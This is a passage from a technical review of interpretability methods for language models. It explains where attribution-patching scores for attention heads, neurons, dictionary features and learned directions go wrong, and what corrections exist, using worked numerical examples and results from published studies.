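| Whole row | 0.99 and 0.01 | 2.99 | 0.98 |
| First weight only | 0.99 and 0.99 | 4.95 | 2.94 |
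| Second weight only | 0.01 and 0.01 | 0.05 | −1.96 |

The weights in the last two rows add up to 1.98 and 0.02 rather than 1, so no softmax could produce them. Patching one weight measures the effect of making a single link stronger or weaker while the others stay fixed. This effect includes any component that all the values share, which the head would output wherever it attended. With values of 1 and 0, the two single-weight effects would be 0.98 and 0.

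Nanda suggests rescaling the weights after the patch so that they sum to 1, or subtracting an average value vector first. Subtracting the average, 2.5, leaves values of 0.5 and −0.5, and each weight then has an effect of 0.49.

Patching a single attention score keeps the weights summing to 1, but sources with the same attention pattern can produce different results. Adding the same number to every score in a row doesn't change the weights, so source rows of $(4.6, 0)$ and $(14.6, 10)$ give the same pattern. Copying only the first number into a base row of $(0, 4.6)$ gives the first token a weight of 0.5 in one case and almost 1 in the other. Nanda thinks large differences of this kind are unlikely between well-matched prompts.

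He also uses a version that needs only one prompt, which multiplies each weight by its gradient. This approximates the effect of setting the weight to zero, and it screens out links with a lot of attention but little influence on the answer. With only one prompt, however, the scores also reflect parts of the task that comparing two prompts would cancel out because both share them, such as recognising that the answer should be a name.

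### The query–key correction

In the worked example, taking the gradient at the attention weights instead of the attention scores removes the whole error. Kramár and colleagues apply this idea to queries and keys in AtP\*, their improved version of attribution patching. They recompute the softmax exactly and use a linear estimate only for the computation after it.

For queries, the procedure has four steps:

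1. Run the source prompt and save the queries.
2. Run the base prompt and save the keys, the attention weights and the gradient of the metric with respect to those weights.
3. Combine each source query with the base keys and apply the softmax, which gives the row of weights $\alpha'$ that a real patch of that query would produce.
4. Multiply the change in the row by the saved gradient:

$$\hat\Delta_q = \sum_j (\alpha'_j - \alpha_j)\,g_j.$$

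The recomputed row generally differs from the source run's row, which uses the source keys as well as the source query. Using the source run's row would estimate the effect of changing the query and all the keys together.

Keys need more work because a key affects every later position. For each of $T$ keys, the obvious method recomputes up to $T$ rows of up to $T$ weights, so its cost grows with $T^3$. Kramár and colleagues avoid this by noting that a patched key changes only one attention score in each row, and the other tokens keep their proportions to one another. If the score for token $t$ changes by $\delta s_t$, its new weight is

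$$\alpha'_t = \sigma\!\left(\log\frac{\alpha_t}{1-\alpha_t} + \delta s_t\right),$$

where $\sigma(x) = 1/(1+e^{-x})$. The row then contributes

$$\frac{\alpha'_t-\alpha_t}{1-\alpha_t}\Big(g_t - \sum_k\alpha_k g_k\Big)$$

to the key's score, and summing over rows gives the total. The cost now grows with $T^2$. The plain estimate has the same bracket but multiplies it by $\alpha_t\,\delta s_t$. In the worked example, the bracket is 0.99, the plain multiplier is 0.092 and the corrected one is 0.990.

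Correcting all queries and keys adds less than two forward passes of compute to the about four that plain attribution patching takes. The correction combines easily with GradDrop because it needs only the gradient at the attention weights.

Kramár and colleagues tested the correction on Pythia-12B, with a prompt about Barcelona's country as the base and one about Beijing's as the source. They ranked each head's queries, keys, values and outputs by exact effect and by estimated effect. The plain estimate ranked many important queries and keys far too low. In many of these cases the patch changed an attention weight substantially, as expected from saturation. The correction made such misses much rarer, and on this prompt pair it helped more than GradDrop. Because the test compares only ranks, it supports using the corrected scores to draw up a shortlist but doesn't show that their magnitudes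 are accurate.

The correction covers only the softmax of the patched head. If a query in layer 3 matters because it changes a saturated pattern in layer 8, the estimate still relies on the local slope in layer 8 and can miss the effect.

### Tokens that compensate for one another

Gradients at attention scores can also be small because several tokens carry the same information. GIM, the method from *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation*, targets this case. The softmax derivative can be rewritten as

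$$\frac{\partial M}{\partial s_j} = \alpha_j\sum_{k\neq j}\alpha_k\,(g_j-g_k).$$

If all tokens with substantial weight have similar gradients $g$, every term is close to zero. Lowering one token's attention score shifts its weight to the others, which supply nearly the same value. The researchers call this *attention self-repair*.

Take three tokens with weights 0.495, 0.495 and 0.01, and values 1, 1 and 0. The output is 0.99.

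| Attention scores removed | Output | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| First | 0.980 | −0.01 |
| Second | 0.980 | −0.01 |
| First and second | 0 | −0.99 |

The joint effect is about 50 times the sum of the separate effects. The gradient at the first attention score is only 0.005, so the linear estimate correctly predicts that removing that score has a tiny effect.

The AtP\* correction handles one version of this case, in which a query patch changes both scores at once. Two tokens with the same value behave like one token with a weight of 0.99, so moving attention from them to the third token repeats the saturation example, and recomputing the row gives the right answer. For a patch of one key, the corrected estimate correctly stays small. Neither estimate measures the importance of an earlier component that changes both keys together.

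GIM is meant to capture such joint effects by changing only the backward pass. It divides the attention scores by a temperature of 2, recomputes the softmax, and uses the resulting flatter weights in the derivative. In the example, these weights are about 0.467, 0.467 and 0.066. The third token now gets more weight, and because its value differs from the others, the gradient at the first score rises from 0.005 to 0.031. If the derivative also includes the factor of ½ from the temperature, the new gradient is half as large.

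The researchers developed this rule empirically and chose the temperature using one Gemma-2 model and two datasets. To check that self-repair occurs in real models, they searched the most influential 1% of attention weights for rows where at least two tokens had a weight above 0.01 and nearly equal gradients. Every input contained such cases, with an average of 65 to 1,200 per input depending on the model and dataset. The count also depends on the thresholds, which they set only to get a countable sample. In these cases, removing the two largest attention scores together consistently had a larger effect than the sum of the effects of removing each one separately.

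The joint effect is the right one to estimate if the change under study would affect several attention scores at once. GIM assumes that this is always the case, though the researchers acknowledge that the assumption may be wrong for some inputs and interventions. The altered gradient therefore estimates a different effect from the effect of patching one score.

Besides freezing the norm, GIM halves the gradient wherever the model multiplies two activations, including queries with keys and attention weights with values. This avoids double counting. Suppose a number $x$ produces a query of $4x$ and a key of $5x$, so the attention score is $20x^2$. Changing $x$ from 3 to 0 lowers the score by 180, but the gradient estimate is 360 because it counts the change once through the query and once through the key. Halving the estimate gives the correct value of 180.

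However, halving works here because the source value is zero. If $x$ changes from 3 to 2, the score falls by 100. The plain estimate of that fall is 120 and the halved estimate is 60, so halving increases the error. Patches between matched prompts often resemble this smaller change. The paper raises a separate concern, that one component's write may affect the query much more than the key. If it affects only the query, there is no double counting, and halving makes a correct estimate too small.

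### Freezing the pattern

Researchers can also avoid the softmax by treating the attention weights as constants in the backward pass. With $\alpha$ fixed, the head output $\sum_j\alpha_j v_j$ is linear in the values, so a linear estimate of how the head responds to new values is exact, however large the change. Nanda suggests doing this to make heads easier to analyse.

Freezing the attention pattern omits every effect that comes from changing it, so queries and keys score exactly zero. In the earlier example, where the weight rose from 0.01 to 0.99 and the value from 1 to 2, the frozen score is 0.01 and the full effect is 1.97. The score exactly matches the effect of an intervention that holds the pattern at its base values, so comparing the two wouldn't reveal the missing 1.96.

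How much of an effect is lost by freezing the attention weights depends on the intervention. In *Whose Effect Is It?*, patching whole states kept 0.90 of its effect when the weights were frozen. But for patches along a learned direction, the part of the effect outside the route under study ran largely through the attention weights at the position where the model gives its answer. A check with one kind of patch therefore doesn't show that freezing is safe for another.

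### Explaining where a head looks

The nodes of Anthropic's *attribution graphs* are learned features, which are directions in the model's activations that often correspond to a recognisable property. The graphs originally froze attention patterns, which makes the edges between features linear. In an example from *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025), Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally". The graph shows a strong edge from the earlier "Sally" to the answer, but because attention patterns are frozen, it doesn't explain why the model attended to that token.

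Their method, *QK attribution*, uses the fact that an attention score is linear in the query-side state and in the key-side state separately. They write the two states as sums of feature vectors, $\sum_m a_m f_m$ and $\sum_n b_n h_n$, counting a bias and the unexplained remainder as extra terms. The attention score is then a sum over pairs:

$$s = \sum_m\sum_n a_m b_n\; f_m^\top W_{QK}\, h_n,$$

where $W_{QK}$ combines the head's query and key matrices. Each term shows how much one feature at the attending position and one feature at the other token raise or lower the score. If the model normalises the states first, the researchers apply a linear approximation of that step to the features.

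They also need to know which heads to examine, so they divide each edge of the graph among the heads that carry it. For a source feature and a target feature with activations $a_s$ and $a_t$ and vectors $v_s$ and $v_t$, head $h$ contributes

$$a_s a_t\,\big(v_t^\top O_h V_h v_s\big)\,\alpha_h,$$

where $V_h$ and $O_h$ are its value and output matrices and $\alpha_h$ is its attention weight between the two positions. This calculation still holds the pattern fixed, and QK attribution then explains the pattern separately. The researchers place features at every layer, so several heads in the same layer can carry an edge, but a chain of heads across layers can't. In exchange, attributions through MLPs are no longer linear.

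For the "Aunt Sally" prompt, the relevant heads appear to search both for names in general and for names of aunts or uncles. Kamath and colleagues tested this by removing the "name of aunt or uncle" features from the key side of about 3% to 10% of heads, leaving the values unchanged. The model stopped repeating "Sally" and predicted generic aunt names instead. When they also froze the attention patterns of all other heads, they got the same effect by editing fewer than half as many heads, which suggests that other heads normally compensate.

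A second case shows more clearly what a frozen graph can miss. The model answers "Yes" when asked whether the colour of a banana is yellow, and "No" when asked whether it is red. In both graphs, features at "banana" feed the answer, but those features don't explain why the answers differ. The difference is in which heads carry them. Some heads attend to "banana" when the stated colour fits, and others when it doesn't. On the "yellow" prompt, replacing a "yellow" feature with a "red" one on the query side of these heads changed the answer to "No".

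QK attribution explains an attention score, not an attention weight. A pair of features that adds 3 to every token's score doesn't change the pattern. Weights also saturate, so if one of two tokens leads by 9.19, removing a pair worth 3 lowers its weight only from 0.9999 to 0.998. To explain why a head attends more to one token than another, a researcher has to compare the terms in both tokens' scores, and Kamath and colleagues don't yet have an automatic way to find the important inhibitory ones. Some models also use rotary position embeddings, which make the score depend on token positions in a way the features don't capture. In a multiple-choice example, the unexplained remainder hid the inputs that produced the "correct answer" feature.

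*Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (2026) attributes a single attention weight and so includes the competition between tokens. It scales the row of attention scores up from zero, where all weights are equal, and adds up each contribution's effect on the chosen weight along the way. If contribution $i$ adds $C_{ij}$ to the score of token $j$, its share of the weight on token $t$ is

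$$\int_0^1 p_t(u)\Big(C_{it} - \sum_j C_{ij}\,p_j(u)\Big)\,du,$$

where $p(u)$ is the row of weights when the scores are at a fraction $u$ of their full size. A contribution that raises every token's score equally now gets zero. In a two-token row with a weight of 0.99, the shares sum to 0.49, the rise from an even split. If one contribution supplies 3 of the 4.595 lead and another supplies the rest, they get 0.32 and 0.17. These shares still describe one weight, so connecting them to the model's answer requires a further step.

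Chen, van Stein and Plaat (2026), in *Every Component is a Lookup*, trace credit from the answer back through the whole model without gradients or patches. They split each attention score among the earlier components' writes, so they don't need a trained set of features. They measure how strongly a write shapes a row of attention scores by the standard deviation of its contributions across tokens, which ignores anything added equally to all of them. On GPT-2 small, the method recovered three known connections between heads in the name task and correctly identified whether each used the query, key or value. The versions that trace all three inputs give each a fixed weight of one third, so the method can show which routes exist, but the balance between where a head attends and what it moves is an assumption that only patching can check.

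## Neurons, learned features and subspaces

An MLP's write is a sum over its neurons, so researchers can score each neuron separately. They also score units that the architecture doesn't define, such as learned features and directions. A score for one of these units can mislead even when the gradient is accurate, because the unit may not match anything the model uses.

### A neuron before and after its activation function

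Suppose a neuron applies the ReLU, $\max(0,x)$, to its input, and its output adds to the metric with weight 1. The input is −1 on the base run and 2 on the source run.

| Interface | Change | Gradient on the base run | Score | Exact effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the ReLU | 3 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| After the ReLU | 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 |

The two interfaces are equivalent, so the entire difference between their scores is estimation error. With the runs exchanged, the score before the ReLU is −3, while the score after it is −2, which is again the correct value. GPT-2 uses the GELU, a smooth function similar to the ReLU that dips slightly below zero for negative inputs. Its slope at −1 is −0.083, so with the runs in the original order, the score before the GELU is −0.25, although the exact effect is +2.11.

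A researcher can score an MLP's neurons before or after the activation function. Scores taken before it add up to the score of the MLP's normalised read, and those taken after it add up to the score of its write, so the choice determines which of the two is divided among the neurons.

Many recent models, including those of the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families, use *gated* MLPs, in which each neuron multiplies two numbers. One is a weighted sum of the normalised state that has passed through an activation function (the gate), and the other is a second weighted sum that has not (the up value). The product multiplies the neuron's output vector. "The neuron before its activation function" then covers only one of the two factors. Suppose the gate, measured after its function, goes from 0 to 2 while the up value goes from 1 to 3:

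| Patch | Exact effect | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Gate alone | 2 | 2 |
| Up value alone | 0 | 0 |
| Gate and up value together | 6 | 2 |
| Product | 6 | 6 |

In a gated neuron, the product corresponds to an ordinary neuron's output. Patching the gate alone measures a different effect from patching the product. Patching both factors has the same effect as patching the product, but the gradient estimate for the factors omits the 4 that arises only when both change together.

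### Features from a learned dictionary

A single neuron often responds to several unrelated concepts. Researchers therefore train a *sparse dictionary*, a small auxiliary network that rewrites an activation as a combination of a few directions chosen from a long list. In *circuit-tracer*, Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues (2025) describe an encoder that computes non-negative feature activations $z$, most of them zero, and a decoder that multiplies each $z_i$ by a fixed vector $d_i$ and adds up the results. The dictionary often has at least 32 times as many features as the activation has dimensions.

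A *sparse autoencoder* (SAE) reconstructs its input activation. A *transcoder* predicts an MLP's output from the MLP's input. A cross-layer transcoder also predicts contributions to the outputs of later MLPs. SAE features usually combine many neurons, each with its own nonlinearity, which makes it hard to trace one feature's effect on another through an MLP. Transcoders avoid this difficulty by replacing the MLP.

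The reconstruction is never perfect. If $b$ is a constant vector and $\varepsilon$ the reconstruction error, an activation $h$ is

$$h = b + \sum_i z_i d_i + \varepsilon.$$

With $g$ as the gradient of the metric at $h$, the score of feature $i$ is

$$(g\cdot d_i)\,\delta z_i,$$

where $\delta z_i$ is the feature's source activation minus its base activation. To estimate the effect of deleting the feature instead, one sets its source activation to zero. The corresponding real intervention adds $\delta z_i\,d_i$ to the activation and leaves everything else, including the error, at its base value.

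The feature scores add up to the score of $h$ only if the error's score, $g\cdot\delta\varepsilon$, is included. This term can be large even when the dictionary reconstructs $h$ well. Suppose $h$ changes by $(3,1)$ and the features capture $(3,0)$, which is 90% of the squared change. If the gradient is $(1,4)$, the features score 3 and the error scores 4. Circuits built from features therefore include *error nodes*. An error node's score measures how much influence the features fail to explain, but doesn't identify what carries that influence.

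### Exact scores for a substitute model

An attribution graph connects features across layers, and its edges are direct effects. Hanna and colleagues implement the method for language models of up to 14 billion parameters, and Mazur, Konovalova and Alanov (2026), in *DifFRACT*, spell out the substitute model behind it. On one particular input, they make three replacements:

1. Each attention layer uses the attention pattern from this input, whatever its queries and keys would now be.
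2. Each norm uses the divisor from this input.
3. Each MLP becomes its transcoder plus the reconstruction error recorded on this input.

None of the replacements changes the output on this input. To find what activated a target feature, they start the backward pass at the target and stop the gradient at every MLP output. If $g_t$ is the resulting gradient at the point where source feature $i$ writes to the stream, the edge from the source to the target is

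$$z_i\,(d_i\cdot g_t).$$

The target is the feature's *pre-activation*, its value before the encoder's ReLU. The edges into it, including those from error nodes and token embeddings, add up to it exactly, apart from a constant. This sum also helps explain why a feature is inactive. For example, a feature with an activation of 0 might have a pre-activation of −1, with +4 from some sources and −5 from others.

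These scores compare each source with zero, so one prompt is enough. They are exact in the substitute model, which matches the original on this input but can respond differently to a change. Suppose an MLP reads $r=2$ and writes $r^2=4$. Its transcoder has one feature, with activation $\max(0,r)$ and decoder weight 1.5, so it writes 3, and the recorded error adds the other 1. If $r$ falls to 0, the substitute's output falls by 3, matching the graph's score. The original's output falls by 4, because the real error also falls from 1 to 0, while the substitute keeps it fixed at 1. The fixed attention patterns and norms add to this gap.

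### Testing a graph on the real model

Because of this gap, researchers check a graph by changing features while the real model runs. The "Aunt Sally" experiment in the previous section was one such check.

Mazur and colleagues apply the method to FLUX.1[schnell], a diffusion transformer that turns noise into an image over several denoising steps. The model carries 1,024 image positions and 512 text positions in separate streams that interact through joint attention. The transcoders also take the denoising step as an input. Without this input, the text-stream transcoders had twice the error or needed several times as many active features. Each graph explains one feature at one layer, position and denoising step rather than a whole image. Computing a graph takes up to 1,000 backward passes, or about 40 minutes on one H100 processor.

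Their interventions multiply a feature's activation by a chosen factor. Only the MLP that contains the feature runs through its transcoder. The rest of the model computes normally, including 38 later blocks that the graphs don't cover, so a successful intervention is evidence about the original model, not just the substitute.

The researchers inspected about 2,000 features and built about 150 graphs to find hypotheses worth testing. In ten experiments, annotators compared images with and without the intervention, not knowing which was which. Five of the experiments had three annotators, whose pairwise agreement was 0.71 to 0.80 on Cohen's kappa, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

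One comparison tested ways to overcome the model's preference for an object's usual colour. Changing features chosen from the graph succeeded more often than changing the target feature alone, and it destroyed the object less often than changing the same number of features chosen because they were active together. This supports using the graphs to choose interventions, but it doesn't test whether individual edge scores are the right size.

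### The argument that a patched direction can mislead

A researcher can also patch an activation along a single direction $v$ of length 1. With $\delta$ as the difference between the source and base activations, the patch and its attribution score are

$$a_b \;\to\; a_b + (v\cdot\delta)\,v, \qquad \hat\Delta(v) = (g\cdot v)(v\cdot\delta).$$

*Distributed alignment search* (DAS) finds $v$ by training. It adjusts the direction until patching along it makes the model give the answer that the researcher's hypothesis predicts. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, argue that such a direction can work without being part of the model's normal computation:

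1. A patch along $v$ has an effect only if the two runs differ along $v$ and the output responds to changes along $v$.
2. These two properties can come from unrelated directions. A *disconnected* direction differs between the runs but has no effect on the output. A *dormant* direction could affect the output but has the same value in both runs.
3. If $v$ is halfway between the two, the difference along the disconnected direction makes the patch move the activation along the dormant one.
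4. Most MLPs offer both kinds of direction. In GPT-2 small, an MLP's 3,072 neurons feed a write of only 768 numbers, so at least 2,304 dimensions of neuron activity are disconnected.
5. A successful patch therefore doesn't show that the model normally uses $v$.

Their toy network turns an input $x$ into three hidden numbers, $(x,0,x)$, and outputs $2h_2+h_3$, which equals $x$. The first number is disconnected, the second is dormant, and the third carries the signal. With a base input of 1 and a source input of 5, patching $h_1$ alone or $h_2$ alone leaves the output at 1. Patching along $(1,1,0)/\sqrt2$ changes the hidden layer from $(1,0,1)$ to $(3,2,1)$, which raises the output by 4, to 5. The network is linear, so the attribution score is also exactly 4. Improving the gradient estimate can't reveal this problem, because the estimate is already correct for the patch.

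Makelov and colleagues then looked for the effect in GPT-2 small's name task, using pairs of prompts that differ in the order of the two names. They trained one direction on the neurons of MLP 8 and another on the state after layer 8, both at the final token. To test each direction, they removed its disconnected part and patched along the rest. No direction in the state is disconnected from everything downstream, so there they counted a direction as disconnected if it does not affect the queries of the three main name-copying heads.

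| Patch | Fall in logit difference | Answers flipped |
|---|---|---|
| Direction in MLP 8 | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same, without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| All neurons of MLP 8 | −8% | 0% |
| Direction in the state | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The same, without its disconnected part | 127.5% | 63.1% |
| Whole state | 123.6% | 54.8% |

Without the disconnected part, the MLP direction loses most of its effect, while the state direction keeps nearly all of its effect. Patching the whole MLP slightly helps the original answer. DAS also found an even stronger direction in an MLP whose weights had been replaced with random numbers, which is hard to explain if DAS had found something the MLP learned.

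### The reply

In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) accept the geometry but reject the word "illusion". A model's representations need not avoid directions that the next weight matrix maps to zero, so even a genuine representation can have a disconnected part.

They apply the removal test to $h_3$, the hidden number that carries the signal in the toy network. Removing the disconnected part of its direction, $(0,0,1)$, leaves $(0,0.4,0.2)$. Patching with this shorter vector raises the output to 1.8 instead of 5, so the test rejects the correct direction.

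This counterexample depends on not rescaling the remaining part of the vector. Makelov and colleagues rescale it to length 1, because they patch the subspace it spans. Patching along the rescaled vector gives an output of exactly 5, so $h_3$ passes, although Wu and colleagues expect rescaling to make the loss larger. The misleading direction $(1,1,0)/\sqrt2$ also passes, because in this network the remaining part of either direction lies along $(0,2,1)$. Without rescaling, the misleading direction keeps 40% of its effect and $h_3$ only 20%. The removal test can't distinguish the two in the toy network with or without rescaling, so the case for the test depends on the experiments with real models.

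Wu and colleagues also question those experiments. An intervention that lowers the probability of the right name from 0.505 to 0.5025 halves the logit difference without changing the answer. The experiments flipped 4.2% of answers, which Wu and colleagues regard as a failure to find anything. Makelov and colleagues consider a 46.7% fall in the logit difference large for one component, since three such components together would flip the answer.

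The criticism of a second experiment, on factual recall, is harder to answer. There, Makelov and colleagues trained each direction on a single pair of facts and tested it on the same pair, so the direction may only force the source prompt's answer. The name-task experiment avoided this problem by testing on new names and sentence templates.

Both groups concede some points. Makelov and colleagues admit that they have no definition of a true explanation, and that rotating the toy network's hidden layer makes the misleading direction look like the genuine one. They also can't rule out that MLP 8 contains two real signals that cancel, though they think this is unlikely to happen in every MLP where misleading directions exist. Wu and colleagues agree that such directions will be common in MLPs. In their runs, DAS flipped about 70% of answers when applied to the state after layer 8 and 4% when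 applied to the MLP's neurons, which supports Makelov and colleagues' advice to look for directions in the residual stream.

### Directions that outperform the whole state

In the table above, the state direction has a larger effect than the whole state that contains it. *Whose Effect Is It?* shows that this is common and traces it mainly to the training objective.

To first order, the separate effects of a state's perpendicular parts sum to the whole-state effect. One part can exceed the whole only if the other parts have a negative total. Suppose the state changes by $\delta=(1,0)$ and the gradient is $g=(1,1)$, so the whole-state effect is 1. The direction halfway between $\delta$ and $g$ has an effect of 1.207, and the direction perpendicular to it has −0.207. For a single pair of prompts, the largest effect of any direction is

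$$\tfrac12\big(g\cdot\delta + |g|\,|\delta|\big),$$

which exceeds the whole-state effect unless $g$ and $\delta$ point the same way. If they are perpendicular, the whole-state effect is 0 but the halfway direction still has a positive effect. This is the case that Makelov and colleagues describe, so their misleading directions are an extreme form of a more general inflation.

DAS usually trains with cross-entropy, which keeps rewarding a direction for making the source answer more likely. At the last state before the output, patching the whole state gives exactly the full difference between the two runs. Directions trained with cross-entropy exceeded this difference in 1,103 of 1,168 combinations of model and task, with medians of 1.64 to 3.00 times the difference across 14 models. When the same initial directions were instead trained to match the full difference, the median result was 3.0%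 away from it.

Earlier in six smaller models, directions trained with cross-entropy exceeded whole-state patching at 16,489 of 18,221 sites. The study then froze the attention patterns after each patched site:

| Quantity, summed over sites | Share that remains with attention frozen |
|---|---|
| Effect of whole-state patching | 0.90 |
| Effect of the learned directions | 0.61 |
| Learned effect beyond the whole-state effect | 0.42 |

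More than half of the excess therefore depends on changing which tokens later heads attend to. In one film-review prompt, patching the whole state at the word "cherished" in layer 10 moved the answer by 0.09 of the full difference. Patching the learned direction moved it by 0.86, but by only 0.09 when attention was frozen. A learned direction can draw a head's attention to a token even if the head doesn't respond to the real difference between the two prompts at that token.

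*Whose Effect Is It?* recommends reporting the whole-state effect at the same site next to any learned effect. The comparison shows how much the site as a whole passes on, but a small whole-state effect could still come from two features whose effects cancel. A learned effect larger than the whole-state effect also doesn't prove that the learned direction is wrong. In the name task, the state direction has a larger effect than the whole state, yet it passed Makelov and colleagues' other tests.

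### Activations the model never produces

Patching part of an activation can create a vector that no input would produce. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a disc of radius 1. If the source point is $(1,0)$ and the base point is $(0,1)$, copying the source's first coordinate into the base gives $(1,1)$, which is outside the disc, 1.41 from its centre. In the paper's experiments, the activations produced by DAS, by SAE reconstruction and by adding a difference of class averages each differed from natural activations by more than natural activations differ from one another.

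Such a departure is harmless if it lies in directions that later computation ignores, but it can also activate units that are normally silent. In one of their examples, a network reads four numbers and assigns class A when the sum of three ReLU units is positive. The third unit computes

$$\max(0,\;h_1+h_2-h_3-h_4).$$

The third unit is zero for both natural examples of class A, $(1,0,1,0)$ and $(0,1,1,0)$, and for both examples of class B, $(0,0,1,0)$ and $(0,0,1,1)$. Adding the difference between the class averages to the first B example gives $(0.5, 0.5, 1, -0.5)$. The network now assigns it to class A, but only because the third unit is now active.

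As a safeguard, Grant and colleagues suggest moving a patched activation to the nearest mixture of natural class A examples. In this network, that point is $(0.5,0.5,1,0)$, and the patch no longer changes the classification. But the point is also the average of the two class A examples, which need not be a natural activation, and the network doesn't assign it to class A. The correction therefore also removes the patch's effect on the second B example, although that effect ran through a unit that class A normally uses.

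Another remedy adds a training penalty that keeps patched activations close to natural ones with the intended properties. On synthetic data, the measured distance between the two sets was 0.007 after training with the penalty alone, compared with 0.032 after ordinary DAS training, and accuracy stayed above 99%. In a 7-billion-parameter language model, adding a small penalty to DAS reduced the distance without lowering accuracy. The researchers warn that a smaller distance doesn't rule out hidden pathways.

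How much this matters depends on the claim being made. In slides about the work, Grant and colleagues distinguish finding *a* pathway that performs a computation from finding *the* pathway that does. An unnatural activation may be good enough evidence for the first claim but not the second.

Attribution scores use the gradient from a natural run, so they don't depend on how the model behaves at the patched activation. On the first B example, all three units are off and the gradient is zero. The score for adding the class difference is therefore 0, although the exact effect is 0.5, all of it through the normally silent unit. The score for replacing the activation with the first natural A example is also 0, although the exact effect is 0.25, through a unit that class A normally uses. The score omits the artificial pathway only because it omits every pathway that is off on the base run, including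 natural ones.

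## The error of the linear estimate and its corrections

A researcher can choose the right interface and still get a wrong score, because a gradient describes only small changes and many patches are large. Several methods estimate this error or remove part of it. Some also change which effect the score estimates.

### Curvature along the patch

As before, $\Delta$ is the exact effect, $\hat\Delta$ the attribution score and $\delta$ the change in the activation. $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives at the base value, called the Hessian. The error is

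$$\Delta - \hat\Delta = \tfrac12\,\delta^\top H\,\delta + \Phi(\delta).$$

The first term is half the metric's curvature along the patch, which measures how fast the gradient changes as the activation starts to move towards its source value. The remainder $\Phi$ contains the terms of third order and above. If $L_3$ is the fastest rate at which the Hessian changes along the path, then $|\Phi| \le L_3|\delta|^3/6$. Halving the size of a patch therefore halves the score, quarters the quadratic term and cuts the bound on the remainder to an eighth.

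Zhang and Wang estimated $L_3$ by probing the Hessian at three points along each patch. The resulting bound held for 82% of head-prompt pairs in GPT-2 and 95% in Gemma-2-2B. It can fail because three points may miss the place where the Hessian changes fastest.

Zhang and Wang found that the curvature of a neuron's activation function $f$, which can be computed without another pass through the model, is a poor substitute for the curvature needed to correct the linear estimate. They compared $f''(z)$, where $z$ is the neuron's input, with the second derivative of the metric with respect to $z$. The metric's second derivative was 2 to 66 times as large across three model families, and the two barely correlated ($r=0.04$). Correcting the estimate with $f''(z)$ gave errors above 750%. They conclude that the linear estimate's error comes mainly from the downstream network's response, not from the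 nonlinearity at the patched component.

The comparison supports a weaker conclusion. Let $G(y)$ be the metric as a function of the neuron's output $y=f(z)$. By the chain rule,

$$\frac{d^2M}{dz^2} = G'(y)\,f''(z) + G''(y)\,f'(z)^2.$$

The local estimate leaves out $G'(y)$, the effect of one unit of the neuron's output on the metric. This factor differs between neurons, so $f''(z)$ could correlate poorly with the total even if the downstream network were linear.

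Zhang and Wang's own measurements also suggest that the local nonlinearity matters a great deal for neurons. In two Pythia models, the median error is about 35% before the activation function and 4% to 6% after it. Only the activation function lies between these two equivalent interfaces, so it accounts for most of the error. For attention head outputs, their conclusion is true by construction, because a head's output reaches the residual stream through a linear map and every nonlinearity is downstream.

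### A correction from a second backward pass

Adding the quadratic term to the score leaves only the remainder as error. The full Hessian of a large activation would be too big to store, but the term needs only the vector $H\delta$:

1. Run the base prompt and compute the gradient $g$, keeping the record of operations needed to differentiate $g$ itself.
2. Take the dot product $g\cdot\delta$ and differentiate it with respect to the activation, treating $\delta$ as a constant. The result is $H\delta$.
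3. Take the dot product of $H\delta$ with $\delta$, halve it and add it to the score.

Zhang and Wang call this the Hessian-vector-product (HVP) correction. How much it helps depends strongly on the interface:

| Interface | Median error of plain score | After correction | Typical reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Head output | 4–7% | 0.5–1.3% | 72–90% |
| Neuron before activation function | 33–35% | 12–16% | 56–67% |
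| Neuron after activation function | 4–6% | 4–6% | 2–7% |
| State | 42–45% | 14% | 66–70% |
| MLP output (one model) | 46% | 16% | 68% |

For neurons, choosing a better interface reduces the error more than correcting the estimate does. Measuring after the activation function instead of before it lowers the error to about 5% without extra compute, whereas the correction leaves an error of at least 12%. States have few such alternative interfaces, so the correction is more useful for them.

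Head 11 of layer 4 in GPT-2 small shows how a large error affects a ranking. On the name task, its exact effect is 0.765, the seventh largest of the model's 144 heads. The plain score is 0.174, which puts it 27th, and the corrected score is 0.404, which puts it 12th. The quadratic correction adds 0.230, less than the 0.361 that remains unexplained.

### The reliability score

Zhang and Wang also use the quadratic term to flag scores that need checking. Their *reliability score* is its size relative to the attribution score:

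$$\tilde R = \frac{|\delta^\top H\,\delta|}{2\,|\hat\Delta|}.$$

Despite the name, a high value means an unreliable estimate. At 0.1, the correction would change the attribution score by a tenth, and at 1 it would double the score or cancel it. The head in layer 4 has a value of 1.32.

They tested the measure on 3,600 results for heads and neurons in Pythia-410M. A threshold of 0.3 caught 89% of the attribution scores that were off by more than half. However, it flagged 40% of all scores, and only 36% of those were that inaccurate. The measure worked much better once they excluded the quarter of components with the smallest effects. Among the rest, it was higher for a randomly chosen bad estimate than for a randomly chosen good one over 97% of the time.

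Computing $\tilde R$ takes the same Hessian product as the one-step correction, so flagging components with it can't save compute when that correction is the remedy. Zhang and Wang report that correcting only flagged components captured 97% of the gain with 28% of the compute, but this figure can't include the Hessian products needed for flagging. The measure is more useful for deciding where to use exact patches or a correction that takes more compute.

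Both the flag and the correction use only derivatives at the base value. If a ReLU neuron is off on the base run, its gradient and curvature with respect to its input are both zero, so the correction adds nothing even if the source value would switch the neuron on. With a GELU, the correction can recover part of the effect. For the neuron in the previous section whose input rises from −1 to 2, the plain score is −0.25, the corrected score is 0.84 and the exact effect is 2.11.

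### When one step is too long

The table covers the earlier saturated example, in which the attention weight rises from 0.01 to 0.99, and a milder patch that raises it from 0.3 to 0.7. All the estimates are taken at the attention scores.

| Estimate | 0.01 to 0.99 | 0.3 to 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| First order | 0.09 | 0.36 |
| Second order | 0.50 | 0.48 |
| Gradient at the midpoint | 2.30 | 0.42 |
| Second order in two steps | 1.30 | 0.42 |
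| Second order in five steps | 0.99 | 0.40 |
| Average gradient at five points | 0.98 | 0.40 |
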